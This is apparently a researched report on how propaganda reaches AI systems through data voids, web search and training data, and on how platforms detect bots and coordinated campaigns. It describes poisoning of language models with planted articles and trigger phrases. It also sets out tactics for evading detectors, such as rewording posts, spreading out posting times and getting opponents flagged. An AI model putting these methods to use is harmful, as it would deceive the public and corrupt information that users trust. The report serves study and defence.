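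No audit measured how often ordinary users receive planted claims. That depends on how many real questions fall into data voids, and only the companies can see what people ask. For example, if one in a hundred questions about the war fell into a void, and a chatbot presented the planted claim as true in 20% of those cases and never otherwise, the overall rate would be 0.2%. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would let researchers estimate the actual rate.

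### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain their results better than LLM grooming does. They argue that if the flood of articles had affected chatbots generally, Pravda citations should have appeared in answers to every kind of prompt, but they appeared almost entirely where mainstream coverage was missing. The researchers also doubt that the network targets voids, because it translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

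The two explanations conflict less than this suggests. A network that republishes everything will fill many voids without targeting them, and at seven articles a minute it will sometimes be the only outlet to have covered a minor incident in a given language. Bulk publishing therefore helps explain why there are planted pages in the voids where such pages succeed. An adversary can also create a void by inventing an event, since reputable outlets seldom report that something didn't happen. The 2025 results do count against the stronger claim that the network had already changed chatbots' answers on well-covered subjects.

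Blocking the network's sites only partly solves this problem. NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding domains and that its stories also exist at their original sources. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, those sites almost vanished from the results, but Claude's answers agreed with the planted claims about as often as before.

Reputable publishers may be making the voids larger by blocking crawlers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large public collection of training text taken from Common Crawl, for articles from state-owned or state-influenced media. Some of these outlets are under government editorial control, while others are independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In English, the government-controlled outlets' share of these pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues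 attribute the latest jump mainly to independent outlets that had begun to block crawlers. Both kinds of state media together made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but the share is far higher in some smaller languages, reaching 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur.

### Propaganda in training data

A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has usually found it by searching. DFRLab searched Common Crawl to find out whether such pages could also enter models through training. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concluded that this material would "almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

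The growth is striking, but the amount is still small. Each monthly release of Common Crawl has about two billion pages, so 40,000 pages are one in 50,000 of a single release and a much smaller share of the whole archive. Russia's openly state-run media supplied far more. Li and colleagues found 8.26 million of their English pages in FineWeb, though many are repeat captures of the same articles. Still, a small amount of text can matter if no other text mentions the same thing, such as the trigger phrase in the 250-document experiments or an event a propagandist made up.

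DFRLab could not test whether any model had absorbed Pravda articles. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab therefore looked for older propaganda by giving the model the opening of a known article and checking whether it produced the rest.

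It continued, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. It also reproduced a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. But it could not continue articles from a site belonging to Doppelganger, a long-running Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

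DFRLab interprets the Doppelganger result as a sign that archived text does not always get into a model, and Meta does filter its data. But models seldom memorise text that appears only once or twice in their training data, so a model's failure to recite the articles doesn't prove that they were missing from that data. A model may also be able to recite the RT story and still tell users that it is false, because its training data included the rebuttals.

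Tests without web access provide some of the best evidence of what models learn in training. The Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the models had to answer without searching. Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest, while Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model scored the answers, so the results call for some caution, though disinformation experts had checked its judgement. The companies presumably train on much of the same public web, so the spread in results suggests that a developer's choices about filtering and later training matter a lot.

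### Is retraining the only remedy?

When harmful text has entered a model's internal settings, the developer mainly needs to change what the model tells people, and there are cheaper ways to do that than a full retrain. DFRLab argues that "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain", which is too strong, though it may be true if the goal is to remove every trace of the text.

DFRLab chose an unfinished model because the later training of chatbots such as ChatGPT hides what the underlying model has memorised. Later training also weakened the planted brand preferences in the experiments by Graf and colleagues, and one planted behaviour in the 250-document study that DFRLab cites to support its claim.

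Further training can also change how a model handles propaganda in unexpected ways. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four models that different developers had adapted from the same base model for different language communities. It asked them in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed wartime narratives, including denial of the atrocities at Bucha. The model adapted for Ukrainian users was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when the questions were in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most firmly.

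A developer can also check a model's answers without changing the model. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* describes adding two sets of the company's data to existing models as guardrails. It reports that this "completely eliminated" a set of known false claims, which the top ten chatbots had repeated in one answer out of five. NewsGuard has an interest in that result, and a list of known falsehoods can't catch a new one. But if the guardrails work even partly, developers have an alternative to full retraining.

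Filtering the training data beforehand is probably better than any of these repairs. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed EU-sanctioned sites and the Pravda network from its training text. DFRLab also recommends such filtering, and worries most about small developers who train on public archives without it.

### From false claims to values

These audits mostly check whether a chatbot answers factual questions correctly, such as whether Russian troops hold Volnoye. They don't test its answers to moral questions, such as whether Ukraine should give up territory for peace. ISD did ask loaded questions, such as why Ukraine was refusing to end the war, but it scored the sources the chatbots cited, not whether the chatbots accepted the premise.

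If data voids are the main weakness, planted articles should influence a chatbot's answers about new policies and local disputes more than its answers about familiar moral questions, such as whether a war is just. A few dozen articles could make up most of what a search finds on a new policy or local dispute.

Caveats may also protect users less well on questions of value. If a chatbot attributes a battlefield claim to Russia's defence ministry and adds that nobody has confirmed it, the reader has good reason to doubt it. But on a moral question, a chatbot will often report that some people hold one view and others disagree. Someone who plants enough articles may get a fringe position into that summary, and accurate attribution would do little to reveal that the support was fake. The Demos study found a similar problem with factual claims, when models treated invented atrocities as one side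 of a debate.

The closest evidence on values comes from research on state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of how government control of the press affects models through their training data. In one, as Li and colleagues summarise it, further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable towards the Chinese government. Waight and colleagues also found that commercial chatbots describe China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The training experiment is the stronger evidence, because the difference between languages could have other causes, such as the views of people who write in Chinese.

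The audits ran in 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author of the study, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state-coordinated media substantially more often than the models in the study did. This may partly reflect better memorisation of all text, and it doesn't show whether the newer models' answers are also more favourable to governments.

Retrieval can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues gave models articles from different countries' state media and asked which country a disputed territory belonged to. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country the articles came from, and English-language articles aimed at foreign readers had the strongest effect. Such questions involve both facts about history and law and a judgement about whose claim should count.

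Both studies compared models' answers with and without state media, so they come closer to measuring influence than audits that only count how often a false claim appears. However, they tested the output of large, mostly open state news organisations that have published for human readers for years. Researchers do not yet know whether a covert network such as Pravda could shift a model's judgements in the same way. They could find out by training or prompting a model with the network's articles and asking it to evaluate governments, policies and wars, as well as to recall events.

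## What platforms and AI companies report about fake opinion campaigns

The best evidence on how much online opinion is fake comes from the companies whose services propagandists use. A social media company can see the phone numbers, internet addresses and payments behind an account, and an AI company can read what a propagandist types into its chatbot. Auditors who test chatbots for propaganda, by contrast, start from a campaign that somebody has already found.

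### Who runs the campaigns

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says the company has removed "hundreds" of covert networks since it began reporting. It traces 53 of them to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China. Meta gives no exact total, but these 108 networks are probably about half of it at most. The others came from 78 more countries. Together, the networks have targeted at least 135 countries, most often the United States, followed by Ukraine and France.

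Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists about 18,500 YouTube channels that the company closed between April and June. One network linked to China accounted for 9,173 of them, including 5,090 closed in May.

| Country of origin | Networks removed by Meta since reporting began | YouTube channels closed by Google, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 53 | about 2,080 |
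| Iran | 41 | 13 |
| China | 14 | about 9,190 |

Neither column measures influence. A network can have ten accounts or several thousand, and Google's bulletin doesn't give view or subscriber counts for any channel.

Many campaigns concern domestic politics. Google lists eleven campaigns linked to India, with about 1,780 channels in total. All eleven supported Indian parties or politicians. The largest, in Hindi and Marathi, had 992 channels. In June Google closed 302 Indonesian-language channels that supported Indonesia's government and 52 that criticised it. Google does not say who ran them.

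Sometimes both sides of a dispute have fake supporters. In May Google closed 151 Korean-language channels that backed South Korea's government and 195 that attacked it. If each channel had posted equally often, most would have cancelled out in a count of opinions, leaving a surplus of only 44 channels against the government.

### Doppelganger changes its methods

Since 2022, Meta has been removing Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian operation it tracks. It links the operation to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company, and to ANO Dialog, an organisation that Moscow's city government founded in 2019. By late 2024, Doppelganger was trying to place huge numbers of crude adverts on Facebook, mainly in Germany, France and Israel. Each was a picture with a few words on it and no link, and the operators did not try to win followers. Meta says its software typically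 blocks these adverts before anyone sees them.

The adverts stopped in late January 2026 for more than a month. They resumed in March, aimed at Hungary ahead of its election, and by late May the operation had returned to France and Germany. Meanwhile, the same two organisations had started smaller campaigns that used invented people and news brands. One of these promoted a party in Armenia's June 2026 election, partly to Armenians living abroad. Its characters included "Ani, 25", supposedly of Berlin and Yerevan, whose picture was probably AI-generated. The network's 51 accounts and pages had up to 20,000 followers.

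The newer campaigns are probably the bigger problem for an AI system that learns from posts. A blocked advert never enters the system's data, but an invented person who shares genuine news articles and has real followers is much harder to distinguish from an ordinary user.

### Faking engagement, polls and expertise

Five of the cases in Meta's report show that the number of fake accounts in a network doesn't reliably indicate the size of its audience. The follower figures add up the followers of every page and account, so they count some people more than once.

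| Network | Accounts and pages removed | Followers | Spending on adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, aimed at eight countries | 1,263 | 280,500 | $100 |
| France and Spain, aimed at France and West and Central Africa | 38 | 189,600 | $21,400 |
| Iran, aimed at the United States | 35 | 79,400 | none reported |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria, aimed mainly at Europe | 88 | 500 | none reported |
| Russia, promoting a fake think tank | 24 | 400 | $6,400 |

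Most of the accounts in the Israeli network existed to support a few main accounts. Meta believes a commercial firm ran the network for several clients. The firm connected its automated accounts to an AI service, which wrote comments tailored to each of the main accounts' posts. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". The comments were meant to increase the main accounts' engagement so that Facebook and Instagram would show their posts to more people, which could work even if the comments convinced no one.

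In another campaign, ANO Dialog and a Russian public relations firm ran surveys under the name of an invented institute, asked Moldovans leading questions, and advertised the results as statistics. In the United States, the same campaign placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, on news sites that accept payment, and surveyed Americans to see whether they liked him. Fake polls are especially troublesome because proper polls are one of the few ways to check whether online opinion is representative. A chatbot that looked up Moldovan public opinion could cite the campaign's figures as if they were independent evidence.

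The fake think tank in the last row of the table was the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts that promoted it. The institute published a "Burke Sovereignty Index", which supposedly measured how independent each country was. Its operators used the index to argue that some countries were losing their sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the EU. They also uploaded papers by invented authors to real academic research sites.

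Hardly anyone followed the institute on Facebook or Instagram, but its papers might reach a language model trained on academic sites. They would also present a political judgement as a measurement, because ranking countries by score hides the fact that what counts as sovereignty, and whether joining an alliance reduces it, are partly questions of values.

Every network in Meta's report used generative AI in some way, from profile pictures to automated production of text and video. Meta says it filters content from known influence operations out of its own models' training data, so exposing a network also helps it identify content to exclude. The filter cannot remove content from campaigns that nobody has exposed, and Meta does not say whether it also removes what real users wrote in response to the fakes.

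### An attack on opinion about AI

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts probably run from China. The first posed as Americans who objected to data centres. Its operators seem to have worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT in Chinese for short English comments, comic strips and picture captions about AI raising families' electricity bills. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the results with links to genuine news stories about the electricity market.

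The second group produced comments and cartoons about US tariffs and American attempts to dominate technology. Its instructions were to show Donald Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a site with comments. Related accounts on X posted that hackers had compromised their ChatGPT data, which OpenAI says was false.

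The first campaign is more relevant to values than most of the evidence about chatbots. It concerned who should pay for the electricity that AI uses, which is a question of fairness, and a fact-checker would have found little to correct in a complaint that linked to an accurate news story. The campaign was also about AI itself. Suppose a city used an AI system to help assess planning applications, and the system estimated from online comments how much residents minded higher bills. Comments from fake residents could then influence the system's advice on whether to build more data centres.

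Discarding every post that criticised data centres would also be a mistake, because many Americans sincerely object to them. OpenAI says the operators were exploiting existing public concerns. OpenAI is not a neutral observer, since it depends on data centres and was a target of the second campaign. Its evidence about who ran the accounts is useful, but it is not a reason to dismiss the criticism those accounts repeated.

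Most of the posts drew little or no response. OpenAI placed the activity in Category 1 of the six-step Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far their material spreads. Category 1 material stays on one platform and does not catch on.

### Articles travel further than comments

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two campaigns that spread further. The first was a Russian campaign in Latin America. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators wrote to schools in Peru in the name of a regional education authority and asked them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. After a Polish news report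 about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera supporters from entering the country.

This response from a politician put the operation in Category 5, the highest that OpenAI had recorded. The operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors about their work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that the operators' claims of success "cannot be taken at face value", because they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

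The same operators apparently controlled a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the center presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It recruited local researchers, who seem not to have known that they were working for Russians. Much of what it published was their original work. A search for bots or AI-written text would flag little of this material, because real people wrote it in good faith.

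The second campaign was Iranian and mainly concerned the war between the United States and Iran. Its operators invented seven authors, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors, and got almost 100 published by small and medium-sized outlets. They also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. Bot Mutiny reports that across the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, campaigns that got material into real news outlets also tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

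The difference may be smaller for an AI system, depending on what it reads. A chatbot that searches for established publications is more likely to find one of the hundred articles than any of the comments. But a program that measures opinion by counting posts would give each comment as much weight as an article, even if few people had read the comment.

### How much of the total is fake

None of these companies reports what share of all posts comes from influence operations, but Meta's figures allow a rough estimate for the known ones. The nine networks in its separate case studies had 1,578 Facebook and Instagram accounts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says users of the two platforms produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter. If each of the 1,578 accounts had posted 100 times a day for 90 days, the total would be about 14 million posts, or less than 0.01% of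 200 billion.

That average is reassuring only for a system that draws on everything at once, because an attacker can concentrate on one subject, where a few thousand fakes may change the apparent majority. Figures by subject would be far more useful than a total, but Google's bulletin usually gives only the language of each campaign and which country, party or government it supported or criticised.

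Fake accounts far outnumber fake political opinions. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. It took separate action against a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated posts to find victims for gift-card fraud. TikTok's quarterly totals of removed fake accounts cover spam and fraud as well as politics, so they don't count faked opinions.

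These accounts can still affect a value signal. Fraudsters who post AI-generated pictures to attract likes add to the data that a recommender uses to learn what people enjoy. Meta suspects that the Pakistani accounts were being held for later use, since older accounts look more trustworthy than new ones. Whoever obtained such accounts could use them for fraud or politics.

The reports also omit campaigns the companies didn't find. If removals double, there may be twice as many campaigns, or investigators may have got better at finding them. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. In principle, the same method could work for influence operations. If Meta had found 20 campaigns and Google 15, with five on both lists, Meta would have found a third of Google's campaigns. That would suggest Meta's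 20 were also about a third of all campaigns, for a total of about 60.

The method requires the two searches to be independent, but the companies share leads. Meta found the Burke Institute network after OpenAI passed on information, and Google credits Meta with a lead about two Hungarian-language sites. This sharing helps the companies catch more campaigns, but it also increases the overlap between their lists, which would make the estimated total too low.

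An AI company sees only the campaigns that use its own products. In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had tried to plan an operation against Japan's prime minister. The user's later reports suggested that colleagues had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports also described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms, and AI models that the group ran on its own computers. OpenAI learned of this effort only because the user edited the reports with ChatGPT.

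### Whether campaigns change people's minds

The companies measure how far material spreads, not whether it persuades anyone. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) looked for persuasion in a *Nature Communications* study of the 2016 US presidential election. They surveyed American Twitter users more than once during the campaign and matched their answers to the posts that could have appeared in their feeds, including some from accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm.

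One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts, and people who strongly identified as Republicans saw the most. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from these accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from US politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in users' attitudes, political polarisation or voting.

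This is good evidence against the idea that the Russian accounts on Twitter swung many votes. It doesn't rule out small effects, and it doesn't cover Facebook or the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked. The researchers could not assign exposure at random, so they compared people who had chosen to follow different accounts. The study also predates chatbots that can argue with people individually.

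The result can be reconciled with the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, in which planted upvotes attracted more upvotes, because upvoting is a much smaller step than changing one's vote. Planted signatures also did little for the petitions on Change.org.

### Why software can be easier to influence

A program that measures opinion by counting posts will count propaganda even when voters scroll past it. If such a program read the same three sources as the average user in the study by Eady and colleagues, about 3% of the posts would come from the Russian accounts. If 49% of the other posts supported some policy and all the Russian ones did too, the program would measure just over 50% support, although nobody had changed their mind.

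Real people can also spread a post without adopting its message, and simulations give some idea of how this works. In *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) used SimSoM, a simulated social network in which who follows whom is based on real Twitter data. Each simulated user has a feed with limited space. At each step, a user either writes a new message or reshares one from the feed, and is more likely to reshare messages with high appeal. Every message has a quality score, which is zero for anything the fake accounts write. The researchers measured how much the fake accounts lowered the average quality of the messages in circulation.

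The most damaging tactic was infiltration, getting real users to follow the fake accounts, which cut average quality by more than half. Once the fake accounts had followers, flooding the network with appealing but worthless messages made the damage worse. Targeting particular users, such as the most influential ones, did less harm than spreading the fake accounts' connections at random.

The researchers chose SimSoM's quality scores and resharing rules, and a real platform with active moderators might suppress fake accounts that the model leaves alone. SimSoM also does not model attitudes, so it cannot show whether anyone would believe the messages. Its result therefore does not contradict the finding by Eady and colleagues, since a campaign can fill a network with its material even if the people sharing it do not change their opinions. What circulates may be all that matters for an AI system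 that learns from reshares or collects posts as text.

### Real people who post machine-written opinions

A campaign can avoid fake accounts by recruiting real supporters. Kunst and colleagues (2026), in *How cyborg propaganda reshapes collective action*, use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which real people post AI-written messages. The organisers' software monitors online debate and selects what supporters should say next. It writes a personalised message for each supporter, and an app prompts them to publish it under their own name. The software then measures the public response and adjusts its next instructions.

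Rules against fake accounts do not really apply to this, since the supporters are who they say they are. A search for identical posts would also find little, because every message is worded differently.

The practice is not obviously wrong. Trade unions and charities have long given their members sample letters to send to politicians, and someone who signs a letter they agree with is not being insincere. Kunst and colleagues write that an app could help scattered citizens get noticed when a platform's algorithm would otherwise ignore each of them, but could also turn them into mouthpieces for whoever controls the software, particularly if they post messages without reading them.

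Cyborg propaganda causes errors in a system that infers values from posts, even when every participant is sincere. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 genuine posts on a subject favour a policy. If an app persuades 2,000 quiet supporters to post once each, the measured split becomes 50:50, as it would with 2,000 fake accounts. The new posts express real opinions, but quiet opponents remain uncounted because no app prompted them to post. The posts are also misleading evidence of why people support the policy, because the software chose the arguments.

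Proof of identity would not correct this, because each of the 2,000 supporters is a different person. If they posted five times each, the measured support would rise to 70%, and counting each person once would bring it back to 50%. To learn the public's actual view, a developer would still need to find out what people who never post think.

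## How well bots and coordinated accounts can be detected

The operator of an AI system that takes its values from posts can try to remove the fake ones first. Detection software scores individual accounts by how much they resemble bots, searches for groups of accounts that act alike, or, in the case of anomaly detection, does both. Platforms keep their methods secret, so most published evidence comes from academics, who have much less data than the platforms do.

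### Scoring one account at a time

Botometer, a free service from Indiana University, has scored Twitter accounts since 2014. According to *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026), the software collects an account's recent activity and turns it into about a thousand features, which are numbers describing, for example, the mood of its posts, its connections and when it posts. A model trained on accounts already labelled as human or bot combines the features into a score from 0 to 1. There is no official cutoff, so anyone who wants to remove bots has to choose one.

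The labels used to train bot detectors are a weak point, because nobody outside a platform knows for certain which accounts are bots. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) reports that in most datasets, researchers or paid workers looked at each account and decided whether it was a bot. Other datasets use rules, such as labeling any account that links to a blacklisted site as a bot. The paper cites evidence that people are more likely to call an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. A detector could learn this bias from the labels, which would be especially harmful in a system that measures opinion.

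### Why benchmark scores are so high

Researchers often report almost perfect accuracy for bot detectors on standard datasets. Hays and colleagues tested whether the datasets were just easy by building detectors that used at most four yes-or-no questions. On one popular dataset of about 14,000 accounts, a single question gave 98% accuracy, two percentage points below a deep neural network. Checking whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake" worked because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters. On another dataset, checking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best detector.

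Such shortcuts fail on new data. Hays and colleagues trained a more flexible model on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for ten datasets. On six of them, the average of the model's accuracy on bots and its accuracy on humans was 52% to 57%, while guessing would give 50%. The model did much better on a few datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

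A benchmark accuracy of 98% is therefore poor evidence of how a detector would perform on next month's accounts. For the same reason, outsiders can't reliably estimate how many bots a platform has. In 2022, no public tool could settle whether bots made up less than 5% of the users Twitter earned money from, as the company said, or a much higher share, as Elon Musk said while trying to get out of buying it.

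### Bots that write with language models

Language models have made convincing bots easy to build. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week competition in which 108 student teams tried to sway a fictional election on a simulated social network. Each team could run up to 40 bots. The bots wrote about 7 million posts, roughly 60% of everything on the network. Half of the students who answered the follow-up survey said building a bot was easy, yet they were no more confident than before that they could spot one.

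*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting these bots with accuracies of 98.46% and 97.50% on two datasets. Its software combines profile details, estimates of whether an AI wrote the tweets, and the order in which an account posts, reposts and replies. It writes that order as a string of letters and compresses it as a zip program would, because a repetitive routine compresses further than a varied one.

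These results may also partly reflect shortcuts. One dataset pairs language-model bots with human accounts from collections several years older, so the software may partly be distinguishing new data from old. The other dataset comes from a simulation. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends a harder test that compares bots with real people who post just as often.

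Bots can also learn to avoid detection. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 80 bots trained in simulations that rewarded them for gaining followers and changing opinions, and penalised them whenever a detector suspended them. The bots then spent five days among human participants, who reported the accounts they suspected. The participants' F1 score, which combines the share of reports that were right with the share of bots found, was about 0.45 out of 1. Combining their reports with AI predictions worked better than either alone. Only 86 of the 225 recruits took an active part, so the exact figures are uncertain.

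An account's pattern of activity may identify it as a troll more reliably than its text. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied 99 Reddit accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, among about 12,000 ordinary ones. Its detector used only a record of when each account started a thread, commented, replied or waited. The detector's F1 averaged 94.9% across trolls and ordinary users, compared with 91.2% for a detector that used the text. The trolls were twice as likely as ordinary users to post again within a minute, and most hardly ever replied to anyone.

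But Reddit had already caught all of these accounts, and 18 of the 99 behaved much more like ordinary users than the rest did. The trolls also operated before language models made it easy to hold thousands of conversations, so newer campaigns may reply more often than they did.

### Finding groups that act alike

A detector that checks accounts one at a time can miss a whole campaign if each account looks normal, but the accounts may still resemble one another too closely. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2022) looked for such similarities during the 2019 British election. They listed the tweets each account had retweeted, gave rare tweets more weight than popular ones, and scored the similarity of every pair of lists from 0 (no tweets in common) to 1. They then linked similar accounts in a network, kept the strongest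 1% of links, and treated the accounts those links joined as coordinated. Other studies compare hashtags, web links, wording or timing, and look for dense clusters of linked accounts.

Some pairs of accounts will always rank in the most similar 1%, even if nobody has coordinated anything. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how similar two accounts would be by chance, given how active they are and how popular the things they share are. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce that much similarity less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the very active pair, because people who share hundreds of popular items will look alike even if they have no connection.

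Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine known operations. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. Only about half of the operations' accounts were active enough for the method to rank, so a campaign could evade detection by spreading its posts over many little-used accounts.

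A dense cluster of accounts is also weak evidence of a campaign. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) searched data on 26 operations and found unusually dense groups in nearly every network, but these groups often consisted mostly of ordinary accounts. When they combined seven kinds of activity, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts they flagged belonged to the operation, depending on how they defined chance.

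Iannucci and colleagues also worked out how strong a campaign's traces must be before anyone can detect it. Every pair of accounts gets a score that averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1, if the two act independently. If both belong to the campaign, the score averages $\mu$. With $k$ campaign accounts among $n$, fast tests can detect that a campaign is present once $\mu$ exceeds the smaller of

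$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{k-1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sqrt{2n(n-1)}}{k(k-1)}.$$

Adding 200 fake accounts to 10,000 real people can turn 49% support into a tie. If a detector can compare the wider activity of all 10,200 accounts, fast tests work when $\mu$ is above about 0.36, and no test is reliable when it is below about 0.20. In the 26 operations, $\mu$ averaged 0.73 after allowing for the hours at which each account was usually active, so a campaign of 200 accounts with traces that strong would be detectable. If its operators could weaken the traces by three-quarters, $\mu$ would fall to about 0.18 and no test could reliably detect the campaign. These limits assume a single campaign and independent scores for each pair of accounts. Identifying the campaign's members is at least as hard as detecting that it exists.

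The test data make real accuracy hard to judge. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024), which describes the data behind both studies, warns that some supposedly ordinary accounts may belong to spammers who also coordinate. A detector that correctly flags them would score worse. But the known operations are the ones that platforms caught, so they are probably easier to find than those still running.

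### Campaigns that reword their posts

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested detectors on a campaign whose members were known for certain, because it was written with a language model and added to a copy of real data from 195 Telegram channels. Detectors that look for surface similarities stopped working after a trivial change to the campaign.

| What the detector compares | AUC against an easy campaign | Change that defeats it | AUC after the change |
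|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords the message | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Posting times | 0.95 to 0.97 | Posts spread over six hours instead of five minutes | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | No link | No better than chance |

Software that compares meaning did far better. It ranked campaign channels above ordinary ones whenever each campaign channel made four campaign posts a day, even if half of the channels wrote in Russian. But when they made only one a day and the stories had no distinctive names, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign. Campaigns about values may be especially hard to find this way. A complaint that a tax is unfair needs no distinctive names, and many people who have never met will phrase it similarly.

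Lowering the detection threshold catches more of the channels in a quiet campaign but also flags more ordinary ones. To find 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the software had to flag 16.6% of ordinary channels. It flagged 30% of those devoted to alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough. Channels that repeated the same sources were the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

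When Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran the same campaigns in a simulated version of Telegram, every detector failed. One language model had written all the posts, which made ordinary channels about 40 times more similar to one another than real ones are. Real channels could also become more alike if more people let the same few models write their posts. Some ordinary channels in the simulation also repeated the campaign's stories, and the detectors often mistook them for members of the campaign.

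### A million accounts

Even an accurate detector can remove more people than bots when people far outnumber bots. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, 5% of them bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the people. It removes 45,000 bots and 47,500 people, and bots then make up 0.55% of the remaining accounts. If the detector catches only half of the bots, they make up 2.7% of the remaining accounts, and it still removes 47,500 people.

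Wrongly banning 47,500 users would be a serious problem for a platform. Leaving their posts out of an AI system's average does each of them less harm, and losing a random 5% of people would hardly change the result, but the errors may not be random.

Suppose the 950,000 people are evenly divided over a policy and all 50,000 bots support it. Measured support is then 52.5%. A filter that removes nine-tenths of the bots lowers this to 50.3%, close to the truth, if the people it wrongly flags are evenly split between the two sides. But if 80% of them are supporters, measured support falls to 48.7%, and supporters wrongly appear to be in the minority.

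An attacker could exploit bot detection by getting opponents flagged. If a detector treats shared wording as suspicious, bots could copy the slogans of the side they want to silence. If it counts user complaints, bots could file complaints against that side. Elmas found that accounts which many people had separately checked on Botometer tended to have higher bot scores and were more likely to be suspended. Suspicion from many independent people is therefore useful evidence, but an attacker with many accounts can fake it.

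### Genuine movements look coordinated

Activists and fans of a band agree on a hashtag, post at the same hour and share the same article to get other people's attention. Cinelli and colleagues point out that coordination, automation and inauthenticity are separate things, since a protest can be both coordinated and sincere, and a lone troll with one fake account is inauthentic without coordinating with anyone. They report that researchers have had good results detecting coordination but only limited success in telling whether it is authentic. Judging authenticity requires knowing who runs the accounts, which similarity between posts doesn't reveal.

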